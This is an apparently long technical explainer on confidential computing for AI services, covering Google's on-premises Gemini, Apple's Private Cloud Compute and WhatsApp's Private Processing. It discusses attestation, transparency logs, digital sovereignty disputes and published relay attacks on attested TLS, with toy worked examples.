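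One destination on Google's firewall list is a "recitation check service". In Google's other Gemini products, a recitation check looks for answers that repeat existing text. Google Cloud does not explain what the on-premises server sends to this service. A customer that is not allowed to let any part of an answer leave the building would need to ask about this before installation.

German data protection authorities have raised the same problem about confidential computing in general. Their joint body, the DSK, wants a cloud operator to prove that it never has an opportunity to manipulate the encryption, for example by substituting its own key for the user's. The DSK also notes that users cannot always verify that a provider is using confidential computing.

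Google gains customers that could not use its ordinary cloud, but gives up physical control of a machine that holds its weights. Guards and locked rooms protect the processors in its own data centres, whereas a customer can open the case and study the hardware for as long as it likes. Google limits what it could lose by supporting only Gemini 2.5 Flash on the connected service, although GDC as a whole already offered the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025, as SiliconANGLE reported.

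### Attestation without a connection

Google also offers Gemini on air-gapped servers, which have no link to outside networks and so cannot exchange heartbeats with Google. This version became generally available in August 2025, while the connected one was still in preview. Its early users included three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecom company KDDI. Shirodkar reports that the US government has authorised the air-gapped product for Secret and Top Secret work.

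Google's announcements do not explain how attestation works on these servers, but attestation does not inherently need the internet. A verifier needs the chip makers' certificates, their revocation lists and the reference values, which are files that someone can download elsewhere and carry into the building. A verifier on the local network can then check a server's attestation evidence, and a key broker on the same network can release the key if the check passes.

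The model owner then has to keep the customer's staff from editing the key-release policy, as with the on-premises key manager in Nvidia's design. The owner could do so by putting the broker in a tamper-resistant device that accepts only policies the owner has signed. A customer could still attack the device physically, but could not change the policy by logging in as an administrator.

The files also go out of date. A verifier that relies on Intel's revocation lists for their full 30 days could miss a revocation for that long, compared with the half hour that Google allows a connected server.

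Withdrawing access is harder still. A local heartbeat between the server and the broker can stop a server that someone has moved to another network, but it cannot convey a decision Google has made outside the local network. Google could give its approval an expiry date and send a technician with a signed file to renew it. Each approval would have to last weeks or months to be practical, and the server would need a clock that the customer could not turn back.

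### The dispute over digital sovereignty

Google Cloud's *What's new with Google Distributed Cloud?* markets GDC as a way to run Gemini in a "sovereign environment". Digital sovereignty usually means that an organisation or country can control its data and computer systems without depending on foreign companies or governments. European agencies ask for it because most large cloud companies are American.

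Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is among those questioning whether confidential computing can provide it, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. In a joint statement with its French counterpart, published by ANSSI (2025), the BSI named three risks of depending on foreign technology: to confidentiality, availability, and control of infrastructure. Confidential computing mainly reduces the risk to confidentiality, so hiding data from the operator would not be enough to address the BSI's concerns.

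*AWS European Sovereign Cloud startet* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the BSI considered it essential for a European cloud that Amazon was building to rule out any outside control or "kill switch", including one that arrives in a software update. The BSI was not discussing Google's service, but a heartbeat whose loss stops the model gives Google this power. Google needs this power to withdraw access to its weights, and the customer cannot remove the heartbeat without also removing Google's protection.

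In April 2026, the BSI turned these expectations into criteria in a catalogue called C3A. One criterion requires a cloud service to keep working when its operator cuts the connections to systems outside the EU. According to heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*, the operator must test this at least once a year, and the service must not become less available or secure. If the heartbeat goes to a Google server outside the EU, the connected Gemini service would fail the test after 30 minutes, though an air-gapped server could pass. The criteria are voluntary unless a law or tender makes them compulsory, and arc42's *C3A* notes that customers choose the ones that fit their own risks.

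In *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty*, Sardar (2026) argues that Europeans who rely on confidential computing also have to trust chip makers outside Europe and a supply chain that an attacker could compromise. The CLOUD Act, a US law, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the data are abroad. theCUBE Research therefore finds it ironic that these companies sell "sovereignty" based on a key they could be compelled to help unlock.

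Companies that sell the technology reply that it reduces the number of parties a customer must trust, though not to zero. Canonical, which develops Ubuntu Linux, says attestation makes sovereignty "programmable", because a policy can specify which hardware and firmware are acceptable. Fortanix argues that control over data matters more than location. In a war or natural disaster, an organisation could move its work to a cloud region abroad and keep the data protected there. Responding to recent reports of a broken trust mechanism, Van Lare (2026) says in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that researchers broke one way of tying a proof to a connection, and that the hardware and attestation itself still work.

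These replies are strongest on confidentiality. A hospital that writes its own key-release policy and holds its own keys can keep its records from a foreign cloud company's administrators. But a programmable policy benefits whoever writes it. Google writes the policy for the connected Gemini service, and a hospital using that service would still lose access to the model half an hour after Google stopped responding.

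The large American clouds are not close to complete independence either. Thomas Caspers, the BSI's vice president, told heise online that nobody will be able to run offerings like Amazon's European cloud fully decoupled for years. The European cloud association CISPE thinks the BSI has already conceded too much. heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework* reports its complaint that C3A legitimises the use of American cloud companies as subcontractors while promising independence from them.

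## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is designed to let users check what its software does with their prompts, which customers who run Gemini on their own servers cannot do with Google's software. PCC runs the larger models behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, when a task is too demanding for the device. The user's device is both verifier and relying party. It examines the evidence itself, and the secret it releases is the key to the user's own request. OpenPcc's client also withholds the prompt until it receives proof, but it relies on Intel's service to examine the chips' reports.

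From 2024 until June 2026, PCC ran only on servers built around Apple chips. Apple then began extending it to Google's cloud, on hardware from Intel, Nvidia and Google, while keeping its own servers in use.

### One request from device to server

Apple published the basic design in 2024 as *Private Cloud Compute* (PCC). In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the Mac and iPhone software that sends requests to PCC. They found that it uses the published protocol, with some deviations in how it handles tokens. On macOS 15.4, summarising an email used PCC, while proofreading a text did not. The device selects between local processing and PCC in the background, and has no setting that keeps every request local.

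A request goes through six steps.

1. The device shows Apple's Identity Service that it may use PCC and receives a long-lived token. It exchanges this for a batch of one-time tokens, which authorise requests without identifying the user.
2. The device asks a load balancer for servers, which Apple calls nodes. The load balancer returns a small set of nodes that are likely to be free.
3. The device checks each node's certificate, which Apple issues only after inspecting the hardware. It also compares the node's attested measurements with a public log of PCC software.
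4. The device encrypts the request with a key, then encrypts that key separately to the public key of each node that passed.
5. The device sends the result through a relay that another company operates. The relay sees the user's internet address but cannot read the request. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token but does not see the address.
6. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

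Suppose the load balancer offers five nodes and one reports a measurement that is missing from the log. The device encrypts the key only to the other four. The fifth node might still obtain the encrypted request, but it can't decrypt the key. The load balancers and gateways can't either, so the user doesn't need to trust them with the prompt.

Newer features lengthen the chain of trust because an AI agent may need several nodes for one task. The contents page of Apple's Security Guide, which ConductAtlas recorded in July 2026, describes "transitive trust", in which a node checks other nodes' attestations for the device. The device then relies on the first node's software to check them correctly.

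### How the public log works

The comparison in step 3 protects users only if Apple cannot secretly edit the list of approved software. Apple therefore publishes the measurements in a transparency log. It can add releases to the log but cannot remove them without detection.

Such logs usually use a tree of hashes, like the one dm-verity builds over a disk. The toy function from the earlier examples, h(x, y) = (7x + y) mod 101, can combine the entries in pairs. Suppose the log contains four releases with the measurements 12, 45, 30 and 8.

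- First pair: 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, which leaves 28.
- Second pair: 7 × 30 + 8 = 218, which leaves 16.
- Root: 7 × 28 + 16 = 212, which leaves 10.

A device that knows the root needs only two more numbers, 8 and 28, to check that the release with measurement 30 is in the log. It combines 30 with 8 to get 16, then combines 16 with 28 to get 10, which matches the root. If a node ran an unlisted release with measurement 31, the same steps would give 23 and then 17, and the device would refuse the node. The proof stays short as the log grows. For a log with a million entries, it needs about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

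The tree also exposes changes to old entries. If Apple adds a fifth release with measurement 20, the new root is 7 × 10 + 20 = 90. Anyone who kept the old root can repeat this calculation to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged.

A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show a chosen user the one that lists a malicious release. Each log would pass these checks. People can detect the second log only by comparing the roots they have received, since two honest copies of the same length have the same root. Apple's research tools let outsiders check the log's consistency, and users can export from their devices a record of the software that handled their requests.

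The log cannot stop Apple from listing bad software, but it ensures that the listing leaves lasting evidence. Outsiders may have to wait to examine that evidence, because Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if relevant software updates become available. Until then, devices can send prompts to a release whose measurement is public but whose code outsiders have not seen.

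### What researchers can inspect

Apple publishes the software images of every production release. These include the operating system, the applications, and readable copies of the bootloader and of the firmware for the Secure Enclave, the security processor in Apple's chips. Apple's Virtual Research Environment runs a lightly modified release in a virtual machine on a Mac. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can use it to list releases, download their binaries, send requests to demonstration models, and modify or debug the software.

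Apple has released source code for only some parts of Private Cloud Compute, including the software that creates and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces the log check, and the filter that limits which logs can leave a node. The licence is restrictive. *Security Research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024), a collection of early reactions, quotes the developer Saagar Jha, who notes that the licence lasts only 90 days.

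Apple also pays for reports of flaws. The largest reward is $1 million, for a remote attack that can run any code on a node with any privileges. Apple pays up to $100,000 for a way to get a node to run unattested code.

A researcher at the security company Sentry used the Virtual Research Environment to find a serious flaw in the program that sets up a node as it boots. Apple paid $150,000 for the report, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), states that an attacker in a privileged network position might have been able to leak sensitive information, and lists every release before 5E290.3 as affected.

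A node running one of the affected releases could still attest correctly, because the flaw was in the approved software. Researchers could use the log to identify the program and the published image to examine it, but someone still had to find the flaw. One check that could have prevented the attack was an empty function in the source code Apple had published.

### Apple's five requirements

Apple set five requirements for PCC. Attestation contributes to each of them, but to very different degrees.

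| Requirement | Meaning | What attestation contributes | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | A node uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none afterwards | Identifies the software that should delete the data | Software that does delete it, and disk keys that change at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, so users need not rely on a promise | Lets the device withhold its key from unapproved software | Code signing, and load balancers without decryption keys |
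| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff cannot bypass the protections, even during an outage | Shows which image the node runs, so researchers can search it for a way in | Leaving out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logs |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot single out one user without attacking the whole system | Very little | Anonymous tokens, a relay, limited sets of nodes and hardware checks |
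| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can confirm that the running software is what they inspected | Ties the running software to the public log | Published images, research tools and people who use them |

Statelessness depends almost entirely on the software. As Dittmar and colleagues point out, a node has to read a request to answer it, and no cryptographic protocol can force the node to delete the request afterward. Apple's software deletes the data after each answer and periodically replaces the areas of memory used to handle requests. The Secure Enclave also gives the disk a new random encryption key at each restart, so any data the software wrote there by mistake becomes unreadable.

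Under the 2024 requirement, a node must keep no user data after it returns the response. The 2026 guide lists a "Multi-Turn Agent" that keeps "bounded cross-request state" over a persistent connection. A conversation needs some memory of earlier messages, but researchers now have to check what the limit on that state is and whether the software stays within it.

### Hiding whose request it is

Non-targetability is meant to limit the damage after an attacker has compromised a few nodes. If the attacker could send a particular politician's requests to those nodes, a small attack would be enough. Apple tries to make requests indistinguishable, so that the attacker has to compromise much of the fleet to be likely to catch the politician's.

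The tokens use RSA blind signatures, which let Apple sign a token without seeing it. In a toy example, Apple's public key is n = 33 and e = 3, and its private exponent is d = 7. The device needs a signature on the token m = 5.

1. It chooses a random number, r = 2, and sends m × r^e mod 33 = 5 × 8 mod 33 = 7.
2. Apple signs what it received: 7^7 mod 33 = 28.
3. The device divides by r and gets 14, which is the same signature that Apple would have produced for 5, since 5^7 mod 33 = 14.

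Anyone can verify the signature by checking that 14^3 mod 33 = 5. Apple saw 7 and 28 when it signed, but will see 5 and 14 when the device uses the token, and it cannot connect the two pairs. Real keys are hundreds of digits long.

The small set of nodes in step 2 limits what each node can decrypt. Suppose the fleet has 10,000 nodes, an attacker controls one, and every request goes to a random set of 20. The attacker's node could then decrypt 20 / 10,000 = 0.2% of requests. If someone sent 500 requests, the chance that the node could decrypt at least one would be 1 − 0.998^500 = 63%. A frequent user's requests can therefore still reach a compromised node, but the attacker can't choose whose requests the node receives, or know whose they are unless the text gives this away.

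Apple says that outsiders can statistically audit the load balancer's choices, in case an attacker controls both the load balancer and a node. The security company Trail of Bits argues in *PCC* (2024) that such an attacker could falsify the statistics unless the auditors measured the traffic on the network itself.

Dittmar and colleagues also tested the tokens on the live service and found that it differed from Apple's documents or source code in several ways. They could use a "one-time" token between two and five times. The service accepted one-time tokens alongside a long-lived token from a different device, although Apple's documentation says the service checks that they belong together. PCC nodes did not verify the signature on the long-lived token.

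These faults mainly weaken Apple's ability to limit abuse of the service, and none of them reveals a prompt. Another finding affects privacy more directly. Each one-time token comes with an extra value that links it to the long-lived token, and a node receives all three. A compromised node could therefore tell which requests came from the same device, though not who owns it.

### How hardware enters service

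The device's checks would not detect a fake or altered node if Apple had issued it a certificate. Apple therefore takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams recheck the server when it arrives at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process.

EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an audit of this process, describes the ceremony at which nodes receive their certificates. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part, and an offline certificate authority signs the certificates. Software runs five checks on each node, and a node that fails any of them gets no certificate. The process includes comparing the node's measurements with the transparency log and confirming that the signing devices have issued no certificates outside a ceremony.

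EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. This supports Apple's account of how it certifies nodes, but the audit did not assess Apple's wider cybersecurity, the performance of its AI services, or the physical security that Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC provide at shared data centres where Apple keeps some of its equipment. Other companies therefore already guarded some of the buildings that held Apple's servers before the extension to Google, which Apple calls its first use of third-party data centres. On Google Cloud, another company also owns and operates the machines.

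### The extension to Google Cloud

Apple built its newest models with technology behind Google's Gemini, and runs the most demanding tasks on Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud. Apple's June 2026 announcement, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, states that the five requirements remain the same on this new hardware. Intel TDX isolates the virtual machines, and Nvidia's confidential mode protects the data on the GPUs. Titan, a security chip in Google's servers, helps verify that each machine boots correctly.

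Confidential computing normally treats the host's software as hostile and leaves it out of the attestation. Apple instead includes the host's firmware and operating system in its trusted computing base and holds them to the same rules on transparency and staff access as the rest of that base. Apple also wants to keep attackers out of the host, because an attacker who controls it may learn something from side channels even without being able to read a virtual machine's memory. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple developed an open-source host stack that outsiders can inspect.

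A larger trusted computing base usually means more places where a flaw can break the protection. Here the measured host mostly adds a barrier, because TDX is still supposed to protect the virtual machine if the host fails. The benefit depends on both working as designed.

Apple also separates tasks inside the protected environment. A dedicated process is the first to read network data for each request, and the service regularly restarts the shared inference software. The attested keys are in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. An attacker who took over the inference program through a malicious prompt would therefore have to break another boundary to copy the keys.

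#### The hardware ledger

Apple controls the hardware of its own servers from the factory onwards. It cannot do this for Google's servers, so it keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. The ledger is the hardware counterpart of the software transparency log, and later changes to it are detectable.

If PCC accepts only hardware on the ledger, an attacker cannot use an attestation key extracted from his own server and has to attack a listed machine instead. The ledger cannot rule out tampering with a listed machine. Apple's announcement does not explain what checks a machine must pass before Apple adds it, or whether the user's device consults the ledger directly.

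#### Two independent roots of trust

Every check on Apple silicon ultimately relies on Apple as the root of trust. On Google Cloud, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for the software attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised. For example, a forged Intel report on the virtual machine might fail because it conflicts with the report from a second vendor's chip. Apple has not published which roots cover each component.

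InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) concludes that compromising Intel, Nvidia or Google alone would not break the chain of verification. This follows from Apple's rule, but only for the components the rule covers. The rule concerns proof of which software is running, and a chip can also fail by letting someone read its memory.

The number of vendors can therefore make an attack harder or easier. Suppose an attacker has an independent 2% chance of compromising each of two vendors.

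- If he needs both, his chance is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%.
- If either is enough, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%.

Forging the attestation of a critical component resembles the first case. Reading a prompt during computation is closer to the second, because the CPU and the GPU both handle the prompt in readable form. Even the first figure is too low if the two vendors share a source of weakness, such as a supplier or a vulnerable type of memory.

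### What an attacker must compromise

| Attacker's aim | On Apple silicon | On Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Run malicious software as an approved release | Get Apple to sign and log it | The same |
| Pass off a false machine as a node | Get a false certificate from Apple's process, or defeat the Secure Enclave | Defeat two vendors' roots for each critical component, and get past the ledger |
| Read a prompt during the computation | Break the protection of one of Apple's nodes | Break TDX or the GPU's protection, usually after gaining access to the measured host or the hardware |
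| Tamper with a server before use | Get past Apple's factory records and later inspections | Get an altered machine onto the ledger |
| Find a particular user's request | Compromise both the relay and the load balancer, as well as a node | Apple says non-targetability is unchanged but has not published the details |

The extension makes it harder to forge a node if the two roots are independent, but it does not reduce the attacker's options in every row. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* disclosed flaws in TDX firmware that could let an attacker with privileged access to the host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a virtual machine's memory. Google had already patched its servers. Before the patch, a second root could have exposed a false TDX report, and the measured host could have denied the attacker that access. Neither would have repaired TDX's isolation, which the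 separate virtual machine that holds the attested keys also depends on.

### The objections

The oldest objection to PCC is that Apple makes the chips, certifies them and runs the service. A commenter quoted in *Security Research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024) argues that Apple could certify a key it had generated outside any real chip, and that users could not detect this remotely. Trail of Bits likewise notes that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. In ordinary confidential computing, the company that makes the processor doesn't run the customer's workload, so it has less to gain from a false certificate.

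Apple relies on its signing ceremony, which involves three teams and outside scrutiny, to guard against forgery. The ceremony would make it harder for a few employees to forge something secretly, but Apple still controls the process. The extension to Google Cloud offers better protection because Apple cannot sign an Intel report itself. Titan alone would not be enough, since Google both designs the chip and operates the servers, as Apple does with its own. The second root therefore has to come from an independent vendor.

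Apple still approves all PCC software and supplies the program on the user's device that checks it. An operating-system update could weaken that program. Researchers can look for such a change, as Dittmar and colleagues did on iOS 26.2 and macOS 15.5, but most users have to trust Apple's updates.

#### Reproducible builds

PCC's builds are not reproducible, so outsiders cannot compile the source and compare the result with Apple's image. Apple also publishes only part of the source. In *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, the security blog flyingpenguin therefore objects that nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source matches what a node runs.

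Apple's documents support this objection about source code, but not the broader claim that outsiders cannot tell which program is running. Researchers can download the compiled image, calculate its measurement, and find that measurement in the log that devices check. They can then examine the exact program. However, reading compiled code is slow, and Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple had removed the labels that would make it easier.

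Apple's published source verifies the signature on the long-lived token, but in the token tests the live nodes accepted tokens with that signature erased. Dittmar and colleagues think the check exists but is not active. Someone who read only the source would have wrongly concluded that the live nodes verify the signature. A reproducible build would not necessarily have prevented this mistake, since a configuration setting can switch off a function that is present in the program.

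Apple has promised to publish all the binaries for Google Cloud too, and to give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode. The open-source host stack discloses more than Apple's selective source releases for its own hardware. Neither Apple nor Google has said whether outsiders will be able to build that stack and get the same measurement that a server reports.

#### Unfinished protections and legal demands

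flyingpenguin also points out that Apple announced the new service before its protections were complete. Apple acknowledged this, writing that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping" towards the full set during a summer preview. It did not list the missing protections, so users of the preview could not tell which of the promised barriers already applied to their requests.

Later in June, Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, presented a scale for cloud AI with levels from 0 to 3. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Level 1 requires a measured and auditable environment, Level 2 adds transparency and non-targetability, and Level 3 adds defences against advanced side channels and hardware tampering. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), Krstić argued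 that most services reach at most the first level. The scale usefully describes Apple's aims, but it is Apple's own, and outsiders need the promised documents to judge where the Google servers fall on it. Apple said an updated Security Guide would follow later in 2026. The guide's contents page from July lists no chapter on Google Cloud.

Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asks what happens if a government demands something of Google that it could not demand of Apple. If the design works, Google has no readable prompts to hand over. A government could instead order Google to alter a host or a machine. The measurements, the ledger and the second root are supposed to expose such changes. Apple doesn't discuss such orders in its announcement.

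It also doesn't say whether users can find out which country processed a request. A developer raised this in a June 2026 post on Apple's forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, and asked whether companies in regulated industries could keep their requests in one region. Checking the software's measurement doesn't show where a request was processed, because the same approved image produces the same measurement wherever it runs.

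## WhatsApp's Private Processing and the link between proof and connection

A phone that checks a server's attestation report must also verify that it is connected to the server the report describes. Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI on WhatsApp messages, sends the report while the phone and the server are still setting up their connection. In 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues showed that an attacker who obtains the right key can pair a genuine report sent at this stage with a connection to a different machine.

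### How Private Processing handles a message

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. Meta wants to offer features, such as summaries of unread messages, that need models too large for a phone, without being able to read the messages itself. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises that only the user's device and the selected TEEs can decrypt a request. Its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated in October 2026), describes the path of a request.

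1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a real WhatsApp user without showing which one.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. The relay hides the user's internet address.
3. Meta's load balancer chooses a server without knowing who the user is.
4. The server, an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine, creates a new pair of keys and a new attestation report for this connection. The phone checks the report against AMD's root key and a log of approved software that the internet company Cloudflare signs.
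5. If the checks pass, the phone sends the messages over the encrypted connection. The server passes them to other confidential virtual machines, which run the models on Nvidia H100 GPUs and have to attest themselves too.
6. The server returns the answer and keeps no messages after the session.

The design resembles Apple's Private Cloud Compute, but its log is weaker. Cloudflare signs each entry in a simple list but doesn't use the tree of hashes that would let outsiders detect a changed entry. Meta gives eligible researchers the software in the log but keeps the model weights and system prompts private.

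The web search feature deliberately sends data out of the TEE. When a question requires current information, the model writes a search query, which goes unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search company. Meta allows five queries of 100 characters each per prompt, so up to 500 characters based on a private conversation can leave the TEE. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the queries, and users can read them afterwards or turn the feature off.

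According to the white paper, the phone and the server can also use the attested connection to agree on a secret, from which they derive keys for live calls or encrypted chats. If the phone were connected to the wrong machine, that machine would get those keys as well.

### What Trail of Bits found

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the service before launch. A team of six did 12 engineer-weeks of work in February 2025 (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*). The team had full access to the source code and the deployed machines, and treated Meta's engineers as possible attackers. It found no sign that Meta could read user data during processing or that the service kept the data afterwards.

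The team reported 28 problems, eight of high severity. By August 2025, Meta had fixed 16, partly fixed four and left eight open, all of them low-severity or informational. Several of the problems concern attestation.

| Problem | Severity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A server could reuse one report for any number of connections | High | Fixed |
| Phones did not compare the reported firmware version with the one in AMD's certificate | High | Fixed |
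| Model servers did not verify the GPU's attestation | High | Fixed |
| Phones accepted any genuine AMD chip, not just Meta's | High | Partly fixed |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the server images from source | High | Partly fixed |
| The software log depends on one honest company | Informational | Open |

Each report authenticated a connection key but contained no nonce from the phone, so anyone who copied the key could have reused the report to keep impersonating the server, even after losing access to the server. Meta's servers now include a nonce from the phone in every report.

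The problem with unknown chips is harder to solve. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from some AMD processors, and those keys are available online. A phone that accepts any chip would accept a report signed with one of them. Meta now publishes a hash of each authorised chip's certificate in Cloudflare's log and watches for unexpected changes to its hardware. Hess and colleagues note that this doesn't fully establish where a chip came from or whether someone has tampered with it. They recommend sealed enclosures with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens them, and a certificate from Meta for each approved machine.

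Trail of Bits did not test physical attacks or review the software of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or Nvidia. NCC Group (2025) separately audited the feature that summarises messages, including its attested connections. Trail of Bits' 28 findings do not include the relay weakness that Sardar's group later reported.

### How TLS and attested TLS work

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web connections. Before exchanging data, the client and server perform a handshake, which has four main parts in the current version, TLS 1.3.

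1. The client sends a greeting that contains a random number and its half of a Diffie-Hellman exchange.
2. The server replies with its own half, and both sides compute the same shared secret.
3. The server sends a certificate containing its public key, then signs the handshake so far with the matching private key.
4. Each side sends a final message confirming that it saw the same handshake.

In a toy version of the exchange, both sides use the base 5 and take remainders after division by 23. The client picks the private number 6 and sends 5^6 mod 23 = 8. The server picks 15 and sends 5^15 mod 23 = 19. The client then computes 19^6 mod 23 = 2, and the server computes 8^15 mod 23 = 2. Someone who saw only 8 and 19 would have to work out a private number to find the shared secret, which is infeasible with numbers as large as those used in practice.

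The two sides derive further keys from the shared secret. Handshake traffic keys, which also depend on the two greetings, encrypt the rest of the handshake. Application traffic keys, which depend on all the handshake messages up to the server's last one, encrypt the data that follow, such as a prompt or a model's decryption key.

On the web, a certificate authority confirms that the public key in step 3 belongs to a particular domain name. Attested TLS also checks what the server is running. In Private Processing, the server signs its own certificate and puts the attestation report inside it. The report covers a hash of the certificate's public key and a hash of a bundle that includes the phone's random number. This is similar to the binding used to deliver a key to a virtual machine.

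### Before, during or after the handshake

A server can produce its report at three different times. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, compares them.

| When the chip signs the report | What has to change besides the application | Attacks known in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | A trusted authority has to take part | Replay and diversion |
| During the handshake | TLS itself | Diversion and relay |
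| After the handshake | Nothing | None |

A report signed before the handshake cannot contain a random number (a nonce) from that handshake, so an attacker may be able to replay an old report. Signing during the handshake prevents this, because the client can send a nonce in its greeting for the server to include in the report. The client also learns what the server is running before it sends any data.

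With attestation after the handshake, the client and server first set up an ordinary TLS connection. The server then sends a report containing an exporter, a value that both sides derive from the connection's secrets. This takes an extra exchange of messages, and the application must hold back sensitive data until the report has been verified. Because the TLS handshake is unchanged, the client can still use an ordinary certificate to check who operates the server. The absence of known attacks is some evidence that this approach is secure, but weaker evidence than a proof.

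### Diversion and relay

A diversion attack connects a client to a machine the attacker has compromised instead of the intended server. That machine's report can pass if the client checks only which software is running. SC Media attributes the weakness to the protocol's focus on software integrity rather than the server's location. A phone that accepts any genuine AMD chip is exposed to this attack because the attacker can use their own.

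In a relay attack, the attacker's machine passes the client an attestation report from an honest server. The report accurately describes that server, so the client finds nothing wrong with it. But the client's encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine, which may have no TEE.

This mismatch is possible because a report can be tied to a nonce or a public key without being tied to the connection's encryption. Anyone can pass on a nonce. A public key identifies whoever holds the matching private key, which should be only the TEE. If someone else obtains that key, the report no longer shows which of them is at the other end of the connection.

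### Seven bindings and three goals

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) consider a data owner who wants proof that another company's computer is trustworthy before sending it data. They model the handshake in ProVerif, a program that searches for ways an attacker could break a stated security property. ProVerif assumes that the attacker controls the network and that the cryptography is sound, so the attacks it finds come from the protocol's design rather than a weak cipher.

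The group tested whether a report is tied to each of three secrets:

- G1: the Diffie-Hellman shared secret
- G2: the client's handshake traffic key
- G3: the client's application traffic key

They proved that every protocol that achieves G3 also achieves G2, and that every protocol that achieves G2 also achieves G1. A protocol that fails G1 therefore fails all three.

They then tried seven values that a server might put in the report. One of them, the early exporter, is a number that both sides compute from the client's greeting. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reported in March that all seven failed even G1. The uses in the table come from a September draft, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026).

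| | Value in the report | Known use | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's TLS nonce | None listed | None |
| 2 | Separate nonce for attestation | None listed | None |
| 3 | Early exporter | None listed | None |
| 4 | Server's public key | None listed | None |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed | None |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | Meta, Edgeless Systems, Cocos AI and a Confidential Computing Consortium project | None |
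| 7 | Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft | None |
| | Proposed remedy | | G1 and G2 |

In the spring, Sardar placed Meta's service in the first row and argued that a TLS nonce doesn't show that a report is fresh. Trail of Bits had recommended that nonce and accepted it as a fix. The September draft moves Meta's updated design to the sixth row, so the disagreement no longer affects the main result.

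An attacker can relay a report tied only to the client's TLS nonce without stealing a key. A report tied to the server's public key cannot be relayed while the matching private key stays secret, and the sixth binding, which Meta uses, fails only if that private key leaks.

### What a shared secret adds

The toy function from the earlier examples, h(x, y) = (7x + y) mod 101, shows why the sixth binding depends on that private key. Suppose the client's nonce is 12 and the honest server's public key is 45. The report then contains (7 × 12 + 45) mod 101 = 28. This calculation does not use the connection's shared secret.

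In the toy exchange, the client and the honest server shared the secret 2. If the client had instead connected to a machine whose private number was 7, that machine would have sent 5^7 mod 23 = 17, and the shared secret would have been 17^6 mod 23 = 12. The honest server's report would contain 28 in both cases.

Now suppose the server combines 28 with the shared secret.

- The honest server, whose secret is 2, gets 7 × 28 + 2 = 198, which leaves 97.
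- The client connected to the other machine, whose secret is 12, expects 7 × 28 + 12 = 208, which leaves 6.

The values differ, so the client ends the connection. The attacker cannot get around this check by asking the honest server to use 12, because the server's approved software uses only the secret of its own connection.

Sardar's group proposes such a value, called a cryptographic binder, and a change to the message in which the server signs the handshake. This remedy ties the report to the shared secret and the handshake traffic key, but not to the application traffic key. The group believes attestation during the handshake cannot achieve the third goal without breaking other properties of TLS. One obstacle is that the application traffic key depends on the server's handshake messages, including the certificate that contains the report, so the report cannot contain a value computed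 from that key.

Sardar argues that the third goal is the one that matters, because the client encrypts its secret with the application traffic key. The handshake traffic key protects only the client's final handshake message. Attestation after the handshake avoids the circularity because all the keys already exist when the server requests its report.

### How realistic a leaked connection key is

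This key belongs to one server's connections and is separate from the chip's attestation key. Software inside the virtual machine normally creates it, and the TEE is supposed to keep it secret. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* states that an attacker would need physical access or an advanced attack on the processor, such as a side-channel attack. The September draft says the failures occur "even without physical access". The two statements are compatible because some side-channel attacks work from software on the same machine.

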